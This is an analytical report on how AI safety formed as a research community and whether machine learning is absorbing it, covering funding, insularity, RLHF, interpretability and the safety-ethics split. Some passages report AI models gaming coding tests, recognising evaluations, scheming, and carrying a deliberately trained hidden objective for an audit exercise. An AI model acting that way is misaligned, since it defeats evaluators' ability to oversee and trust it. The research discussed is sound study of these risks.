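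Britain has become an important public funder. In July 2025 the government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, an international grant programme, with more than £15 million. By the time it announced its first 60 grants, it had added new partners and another £12 million, for a total of £27 million. The programme tries to attract academics from other subjects. One reader responding to Transformer's article on insularity said the initial money had covered only half the projects the organisers wanted to support.

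The *Alignment Journal* also relies on donors. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, paid for its first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added more. NTT Research, a company, provides in-kind support. The founders expect the journal to become an independent non-profit, but it will still need support because it plans to pay reviewers about $3,000 for an average paper.

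Some donors have proved unreliable. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried promised large sums to AI safety and related causes through the FTX Future Fund. The fund closed within a year, when his company went bankrupt.

### Ahmed and colleagues' picture of the community

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, who worked together at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, published a 2024 study of how AI safety became a community. They called it an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to the center's notice for a talk on the research, they examined online community building, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

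Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and starts following the forums. She decides to work on AI risk, takes a job at a technology company and keeps reading safety research on the forums. By then, the community has shaped both her view of the problem and her choice of employer. Forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon can make such a career seem more urgent, and prizes can draw new people to questions the community already considers important.

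This qualitative study describes the practices in detail but doesn't estimate how many AI safety researchers followed a path like the student's. Ahmed and colleagues also decided not to examine parallel communities, including AI ethics researchers, in depth. Their study therefore can't show whether AI safety was more closed than other young fields, most of which also have favourite texts, familiar meeting places and a small group of early funders.

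The study appeared in a special issue critical of the AI industry. Ahmed and three other contributors discuss the issue in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. The issue raises the concern that a few powerful industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in their own publications. This context helps in reading the study but doesn't make its description wrong. When someone posted the abstract on LessWrong, a forum of the kind the study describes, the short exchange that followed was about readability and formatting, and nobody disputed the findings.

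The AI safety community that Ahmed and colleagues described is publishing more than ever, but it now accounts for a small minority of the safety papers at the three leading conferences. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at these conferences were linked to a known AI safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only about 150 of 954 were, although these figures miss perhaps a tenth of the links. The community may still have influence out of proportion to its share of papers, because its members run the main fellowships and advise some of the largest donors.

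### Did working outside academia cost AI safety scrutiny?

Transformer's article on insularity argues that AI safety researchers gained speed and freedom by building their own institutions, but lost some of the criticism that universities and journals provide. A young researcher can get training and a grant, publish a finding online and hear from other specialists while the model she studied is still in use. But the people who fund her, read her work and might hire her may all know one another. If they share a mistaken assumption, they have little reason to question it.

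The article gives METR as an example of how close these ties can be. METR's founder and several of its researchers used to work at leading AI companies, whose models it now tests. Some other staff came from organisations that fund or recruit for AI safety. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, is married to an adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer found that people generally seemed to handle such relationships in good faith. It also disclosed that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

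Connections like these show that conflicts of interest are possible, but the article also offers some evidence that research has suffered. Specialists in language processing complained that newcomers to interpretability ignored the existing academic literature and rediscovered old methods. In another 2025 paper, critics compared work on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, with research in the 1970s on whether apes could learn language. Some ape researchers had seen more meaning in the animals' signs than the evidence supported. The critics feared that people already worried about dangerous AI might likewise read too much into a model's behaviour, particularly if most of their colleagues shared the worry.

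David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they didn't submit papers to machine learning conferences, and reported their usual answers on LessWrong in 2023. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy. Only the first answer shows a preference for a closed community, since the others are practical obstacles that a mentor or more time could remove.

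Some readers disagreed with the article in replies to Transformer. One pointed out that most MATS fellows now publish at a main conference, and that the British institute had worked hard to involve academics. Another thought most of the criticism was a few years out of date, because training organisations once recruited mainly among effective altruists but now advertise widely. The same reader doubted that academia would do better in a fair comparison. But a reader who runs an AI safety programme agreed with the article and thought the community spent too little time checking its assumptions.

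The conference figures support the first of these replies for some topics. Hundreds of interpretability papers have passed ordinary peer review, so AI safety as a whole does not avoid it. The argument that the field avoids review is stronger for AI control and scheming, which have produced very few conference papers and are closer to the community's distinctive worries. Even for these topics, conference review might not be much of a safeguard, since two NeurIPS committees often disagreed about the same papers.

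The article's point about company clearance is harder to answer. Hiring more academics or publishing at more conferences won't help outsiders assess results that a company decides not to release. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its drawbacks. If he is right, even excellent reviewers would see a biased selection of the research. But this problem comes from commercial ownership rather than insularity. A non-profit could be just as insular and still publish everything it finds.

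Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* has since extended the charge of insularity to public campaigning. It argues that AI safety advocates long excluded the public deliberately and should give up some control over their message. That would widen political support but do little to improve the checking of technical research, which needs people with the skill to find mistakes and a reason to look for them.

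Neither side has compared the quality of work that went through different kinds of review. Researchers could try to replicate similar studies from the forums, company reports and conferences, and see which results hold up. The *Alignment Journal* could start by publishing how often its paid reviewers find serious errors in preprints already discussed on the forums.

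## Is machine learning absorbing AI safety?

Machine learning has absorbed some of AI safety's methods, especially training models on people's judgements of the models' answers. It has taken up much less of the research on whether a capable model might deceive or resist the people in charge of it. Abbott, Whitley, and Hambrick and Chen did not write about AI safety, so applying their theories to it takes some guesswork. The verdicts and scores below are this report's own unless a source is named.

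### Can machine learning redescribe the problems?

Machine learning researchers could claim much of AI safety by treating its problems as cases of their own, which Abbott calls reduction. They already study errors, so they can treat a chatbot that explains how to make a poison as a model with too high an error rate on one kind of request. They would then add training data to improve the model's score, which they already know how to do.

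AI safety researchers made this easier. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then at Google, and five colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned philosophers' worries about very powerful AI into five technical problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Another was keeping a system's behaviour good in conditions that differ from its training. A doctoral student in machine learning could work on either without reading any philosophy. This was good framing in Frickel and Gross's sense, but it also made AI safety look like part of machine learning. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) cites a Georgetown University research centre that defines AI safety as "an area of machine learning research".

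Redescribing a problem can leave part of it out. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), a survey of alignment research, discusses 32 papers that treat alignment as a set of safety constraints. Researchers typically collect harmful requests, decide which ones a model should refuse and score its refusals. The survey criticizes this work because researchers often take their standards from existing datasets without checking whether those standards are valid or suit other groups of people. A model can therefore score highly even if nobody has thought much about what counts as harm.

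Suppose a model that writes software learns to pass tests by writing code that returns the expected answers without computing them. If it does this openly, better tests will catch it, and calling it a reliability problem leaves nothing out. But if the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a higher score may mean that it has become better at recognising tests. In 2026 Anthropic used a method that translates a model's internal activity into text, and found signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test in 16 to 26 percent of benchmark transcripts, compared with under 1 percent in ordinary use. This makes the benchmark scores weaker evidence of how the model behaves outside tests, though it doesn't show that the model cheated.

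Abbott's theory also gives an advantage to fields with more portable knowledge. Some AI safety knowledge is portable between AI systems; methods for AI control, for example, should apply to many different models. But machine learning's knowledge is more portable, because its methods also work on weather forecasts, translation and the shapes of proteins. This advantage may matter less than usual, because people are unlikely to lose interest in harm from AI while the use of AI keeps growing. Schools of education have survived by working on a similarly lasting problem.

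Safety engineering, like machine learning, is an older field with a claim to AI safety. Safety engineers have long studied how to keep aircraft, railways and power stations from hurting people. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes one of their tools, the safety case, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry began using safety cases more than sixty years ago. AI developers now write their own, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises how they do so and calls for a return to the established methods of safety assurance. If regulators agreed, safety engineers could gain authority over part of AI safety that machine learning researchers now largely control.

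### Who sets the standards and controls the work?

Whitley's first condition for a separate field is that reputation among its members brings jobs. AI safety meets this condition fairly well outside universities, because non-profits and company safety teams hire people whose safety research other specialists admire. Inside universities, the older departments still decide whom to hire.

His second condition is that the group sets its own standards of competence. Machine learning reviewers judge most of the formally published research, while forum readers and colleagues judge much of the rest. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a written code for the field, partly because Ahmed and colleagues had found that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation. The code would require researchers to share their materials publicly and make their claims easy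 for outsiders to check. It could give AI safety researchers a standard of their own, but only if employers, funders or editors enforced it.

Whitley also requires a field to have its own objects of study and its own language. AI safety researchers have terms that few others use, such as "scheming", but they study the same models as other machine learning researchers.

Companies own the largest of those models and the computers that run them. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power over four years. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team. Researchers elsewhere who may have thought the work was important had no say in the decision. A university can also close a research group, but usually not one made up of tenured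 professors.

AI safety is probably closest to Whitley's professional adhocracy, a type of field in which researchers share technical skills but not an agenda. AI safety researchers have to use methods that machine learning researchers recognise, but they don't have to persuade all their colleagues that their problem comes first, because a donor, a government institute or a company may each want something different. If the label fits, individual researchers have some freedom but the field has little power to direct itself.

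### A score on Hambrick and Chen's model

The ten conditions in the table are a working version of the model in *New academic fields as admittance-seeking social movements*. Most of them come from the history of strategic management and its contrast with international business. They do not correspond one for one to Hambrick and Chen's ten propositions.

| Condition | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
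| The problem is plainly important | Strong | Several governments have set up institutes to study it |
| Neighbouring fields neglect it | Mixed | Machine learning conferences publish many safety papers, but very few on control or scheming |
| Existing departments can't easily divide it up | Weak | Computer scientists can take robustness, lawyers regulation and philosophers questions about values |
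| An outside change brings money or students | Strong | Interest and public funding grew quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 |
| Members share a grievance | Weak | Nothing compares with the tenure refusals that united strategy scholars |
| Members lack a good alternative | Weak | Technical researchers can find well-paid work in machine learning |
| Members have places to meet and publish | Strong | They have forums, fellowships, workshops and now a journal |
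| Established scholars respect the methods | Strong | Most technical papers report ordinary machine learning experiments |
| Members avoid attacking established fields | Mixed | Many work closely with AI developers, while others want to stop them |
| Leading universities and scholars give support | Mixed | Well-known professors take part, but few universities reserve posts |

AI safety scores well on the conditions that help a movement grow, but less well on those that distinguished strategic management from international business. An AI safety researcher can call her experiments machine learning when she applies for a job, much as international business scholars could get tenure in finance or marketing.

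Adding up the scores would be a mistake because nobody knows how much weight each condition deserves. Some conditions also look different outside technical research. For example, a philosopher who works on the goals of future AI systems has fewer alternatives than someone who trains language models, and so has more reason to want a separate field.

### Learning from human feedback

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a system when nobody can write down exactly what it should do. The motive was partly safety, because a system that pursues a badly written goal may do harm. In one experiment they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one each time, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict those choices. It gave each clip a score, r, and the difference between scores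 set the predicted chance that a person would prefer clip A to clip B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, it predicts a 73 percent chance that a person will choose A. Once the model predicted people's choices well, the robot practised to raise its score. It learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

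OpenAI later applied the method to language models, with people comparing written answers instead of clips. In 2022 people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT followed at the end of that year. Because the method made models more useful, companies made it a standard step in building them. Preprints on it and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Machine learning researchers also reduced the computation it needs, for instance with a version that trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

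Machine learning researchers adopted the method of training models on people's comparisons of answers, but were slower to study what to do when people can't tell which answer is better. Most people can choose the better of two short emails, but hardly anyone can do this reliably for two ten-thousand-line programs. A model trained on such choices may learn to write programs that only look right.

Research on this problem is called scalable oversight. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe one proposal, debate, in which a second AI system challenges the first one's answer and a person judges which system won. They also explain how to test such proposals now. Researchers choose a subject in which the model knows more than the supervisor but less than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good answers from the model using only the proposed method, and the expert then checks them. Researchers hope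 that a method that passes will still work when no expert exists. OpenAI's disbanded team had worked on this problem, and other groups have continued the research, but no method has become routine, as learning from comparisons has.

### Interpretability

Interpretability had roots in both machine learning and AI safety. Older research on explainable AI could show, for example, which parts of a photograph had most influenced a model's answer. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues began publishing a more ambitious kind of analysis. In a network that recognised images, they found a unit that responded to cars and traced how it combined signals from units that detected windows and wheels. Many researchers hoped this approach, called mechanistic interpretability, would show whether a model was well behaved or only appeared to be.

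Researchers later applied the approach to language models. In 2024 Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of its Claude models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers strengthened the pattern, the model mentioned the bridge in conversations on almost any subject. This was better evidence than a correlation, because changing the pattern changed the behaviour. Google DeepMind publicly released a large set of similar tools, and the start-up Goodfire raised $50 million to build a business on interpretability. The number of preprints on mechanistic interpretability and related techniques rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Harding and Kirk-Giannini already call it an increasingly influential subfield of machine learning.

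Machine learning has adopted many of AI safety's tools, but AI safety researchers have kept their original purpose. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it, and three succeeded. The exercise tested whether interpretability and other methods could support a safety audit, a question that a researcher who only wants a more accurate model might never ask.

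No method can yet establish that a model has no dangerous hidden goals. Finding a pattern that represents a bridge, or even deception, doesn't show that researchers have found every pattern that matters. Interpretability could become a normal part of machine learning without ever ruling out such goals, because partial explanations are already useful for fixing faults.

### What happened to other research directions

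A genealogy of AI safety compiled in 2026 records 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, such as publications, grants and the founding of organisations, and sorts the research into 18 directions. Separate keyword searches count preprints each year. Some directions are growing, including interpretability, AI control and the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Machine learning absorbed reward modelling, which survives as part of learning from human feedback.

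Other areas of AI safety faded without being absorbed into machine learning. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent should reason, was central to the early community. Its main center, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned from technical research to policy and communications in 2024. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute, which had studied humanity's long-term prospects since 2005, in the same year. Work on foundations and strategy made up 67 percent of the recorded events up to 2013 but only 6 percent from 2024 onwards.

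These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the genealogy has only nine events up to 2013, so 67 percent means six events, and it covers recent years in much more detail. The preprint searches depend on wording, and "AI control" can pick up unrelated papers. A combined search that counts each safety paper once is more reliable, and its count rose from 351 papers in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. Preprints on human feedback grew about seven times as fast, which fits the claim that ordinary machine learning researchers had adopted it. No search can show why researchers dropped a topic or whether they were right to.

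### What counts as AI safety?

How far machine learning has absorbed AI safety depends on what counts as AI safety. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. By this definition, research on biased hiring software is as much a part of AI safety as research on whether an AI could escape human control.

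They defend the definition against two narrower ones. The first limits the field mainly to catastrophes that future systems might cause. They see it in how many researchers talk, even some who officially accept a broader view. The second treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. This would exclude much of the theoretical work on why an AI might seek power, and proposals to license developers based on how much computing power they use, because neither relies on engineering methods.

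Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a good definition of AI safety should explain what the field's typical projects have in common and help reduce harm. Their own definition does the first well. Their case that it would also reduce harm depends on a prediction that people would choose projects more on their merits if they stopped dividing harms into separate fields. This may be true, but a broad field could just as easily neglect its least popular questions, because their supporters would have to compete with many more people for the same money.

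Fearnley and Habli argue that the word "safety" has undergone concept creep, a term psychologists use when an idea such as bullying or trauma gradually comes to cover more things. They start from safety engineering, where safety usually means freedom from unacceptable risk to health, property or the environment. From there, they think, the word has spread sideways to new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and human extinction, and downwards to milder harms, such as a chatbot's effect on someone's mood. They do not recommend a definition.

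A wider meaning of "safety" encourages companies to look for more kinds of harm and to state which ones they have dealt with, but it also causes disputes about what the word should cover. Fearnley and Habli quote the journalist Reed Albergotti, who compared this to asking America's workplace safety agency to deal with discrimination and layoffs as well as injuries.

Accounts of AI safety's history differ in where they begin. If the field grew out of safety engineering, concern about extinction was added late. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety", which would mean that concern about bias was added later. Both accounts can be right about different groups that came to use the same term.

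The same disagreement appears in law and policy. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares a 2022 White House blueprint, which counted discrimination among the harms a safe system should avoid, with a California bill, vetoed in September 2024, about mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could satisfy one and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a boundary object, meaning an idea loose enough for different communities to use together without agreeing on its exact meaning. This looseness helps people form alliances but makes it hard to say who is an expert.

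### The split between safety and ethics

Researchers who study bias, privacy and accountability usually call their subject AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, measures how often they work with AI safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms and 609 matched both.

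They then examined who wrote papers with whom, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5 percent, and for ethics researchers 68.2 percent. These are lower because a collaboration between the two communities counts only once in the overall figure but also counts in each community's own figure.

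The three figures are consistent only if every collaboration falls either within one community or between the two. But by Roytburg and Miller's own labels, 51 percent of authors with at least two papers had done mixed work. A calculation that doesn't count these people separately probably makes the division look sharper than it is.

Roytburg and Miller also describe the links between the safety and ethics communities as fragile. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two communities. But the figure was still 53 percent when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from how co-authorship works in general. A different measure gives better evidence of a split, though a moderate one. Only 16.9 percent of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other through five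 or fewer links, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels.

Co-authorship data also miss people who read and argue with one another without writing papers together. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) repeats a list of four ways safety and ethics researchers deal with each other: open confrontation, ignoring each other, working side by side, and critical attempts to connect the two groups.

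The split suggests that machine learning could absorb technical work from both communities without uniting them. Both already publish at the main machine learning conferences, which can accept a paper on biased hiring and another on deceptive models without either author reading the other's work. Similarly, a sociology department can employ people who disagree about what sociology is.

### A lasting space between fields

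AI safety might also stay where it is, without becoming a discipline or being absorbed by one. The sociologist Gil Eyal developed the idea behind this possibility in "Spaces Between Fields", a chapter of *Bourdieu and Historical Analysis*. Pierre Bourdieu had described society as a set of fields, each an arena in which people compete for standing under its own rules. Scientists, for example, compete for the respect of other scientists, and business people compete for profit. Eyal argued that the boundary between two fields, which sociologists often imagined as a thin line, can be a wide zone where people from several fields meet under weaker rules and combine resources in ways that would be difficult within a single field. He had studied Israeli experts on the Arab world, some of whom moved between universities and military intelligence.

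*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's meeting in August 2026, applies the idea to AI safety through three studies. The first looks at how technical experiments make speculative dangers tangible. Some experiments put a model under stress, for instance, and others are meant to prove that a kind of bad behaviour is possible, which takes only one clear example. The second study maps who collaborates with whom, and finds that people with mixed credentials connect universities with companies. The third examines how employers describe themselves and the people they want in job advertisements when nobody has settled what the work involves.

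The paper argues that AI safety's ambiguities make it a trading zone in which universities, companies, non-profits and governments can exchange what they have. The ambiguities, it argues, are not signs of immaturity or deception. For example, a company might give a non-profit early access to a model, and the non-profit's researchers could then publish their findings and use them to advise a government. The three would not have to agree on whether AI safety is a science, a kind of engineering or a political cause.

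The experiments and publications in the paper were chosen deliberately, not at random, so they can show that such exchanges happen but not how common they are. Ambiguity is also not necessarily productive for everyone. A vague job description, for example, may suit an employer who wants to change someone's duties later.

Terrorism studies is a precedent that has lasted for decades. Stampnitzky (2010), in *Terrorism studies*, asks why participants and observers called the field a failure when its funding, publications and number of would-be experts were booming. In *Disciplining an Unruly Field*, she suggests that it never fitted the model of a discipline and is better seen as a space between other fields. Researchers complained about its failure partly because they were comparing it with that model, and partly because they wanted to reshape the field. Youngman (2018), in *Building terrorism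 studies as an interdisciplinary space*, accepts that a separate discipline would solve some of the recurring problems, but thinks scholars would do better to keep the field open as an interdisciplinary space.

*How Interdisciplinarity Works*, an essay for the American Social Science Research Council, notes that a space between disciplines can in rare cases become an autonomous field, as happened with sociology. AI safety has been an organised area of research only since about the mid-2010s, which is too short a time to tell whether it will remain between fields. The idea of a space between disciplines best describes AI safety's present position, but it is little help in predicting how long that position will last.

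### Should AI safety researchers want absorption?

Absorption spreads safety methods to the people who build AI. Because machine learning engineers adopted learning from human feedback, it reached products that hundreds of millions of people use. A separate department that kept the method to itself would have achieved much less. A larger field also has more people who can find mistakes, including many who have no friends or funders in the AI safety community. If AI safety loses its separate identity, that could be a sign of success, as with international business.

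Independence matters most for questions that machine learning researchers have little reason to ask. A company has more reason to pay for research that could make its next model more reliable than for research that might show the model shouldn't exist. Reviewers who expect a paper to report a higher score may not know how to judge one that argues the score is meaningless. Absorption can also change what counts as progress. Fearnley and Habli repeat a warning about "safetywashing", in which people present an ordinary improvement in a model's abilities as an advance in safety.

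But a separate field doesn't automatically protect unpopular questions. Agent foundations declined within the AI safety community, where donors and researchers had turned to experiments on existing models. Secure jobs would protect such work better than a separate field does, but AI safety has few of them. A computer science department that gave tenure to someone who studies AI control might do more for that subject than an independent institute with two years of funding.

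Absorption may therefore suit some research directions better than others. Once engineers can check whether a method works, they have good reason to adopt it, and absorption probably does little harm. Questions that nobody yet knows how to test, or whose answers might embarrass AI companies, need researchers whose jobs don't depend on those companies.

### What if AI systems do the research?

All of these theories assume that research needs trained people. The groups in Mullins's theory grow by teaching students, and the disciplines in Abbott's survive because departments hire one another's graduates. As of late 2026, AI models write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. They have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

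AI systems that can run experiments could weaken one of the main advantages of established disciplines. A university building up a new subject has to wait years for its first doctoral students to graduate, whereas a company with such systems could expand the same subject within days by giving it more computing power. Allocating computing power would then play much the same role as creating academic posts, but managers would make the decision instead of professors. Whitley's theory fits this situation better than Abbott's because it already treats control over scarce equipment as a source of power.

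Mathematics is an early test case, and it suggests that a discipline can lose its monopoly on results before it loses control over hiring. Pure mathematicians met all of Whitley's conditions for a separate field. AI companies can now produce important proofs, and software can check some of them, but mathematicians still choose their colleagues and decide which theorems belong in a course.

AI safety researchers can't rely on the same kind of checking, because no program can confirm that a model has no hidden goals. Automated research will probably move fastest where a computer can score the outcome, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. Machine learning also absorbs these problems most easily, so automation could widen the gap in progress between them and the problems the field doesn't absorb. People may also have to decide whether to trust an AI system's research on AI systems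 like itself.

If AI systems wrote most research papers, universities would still need people to teach computer science, so teaching may protect the older disciplines for longer. AI safety has very few undergraduates, so its researchers would not have a large teaching programme to justify their jobs.
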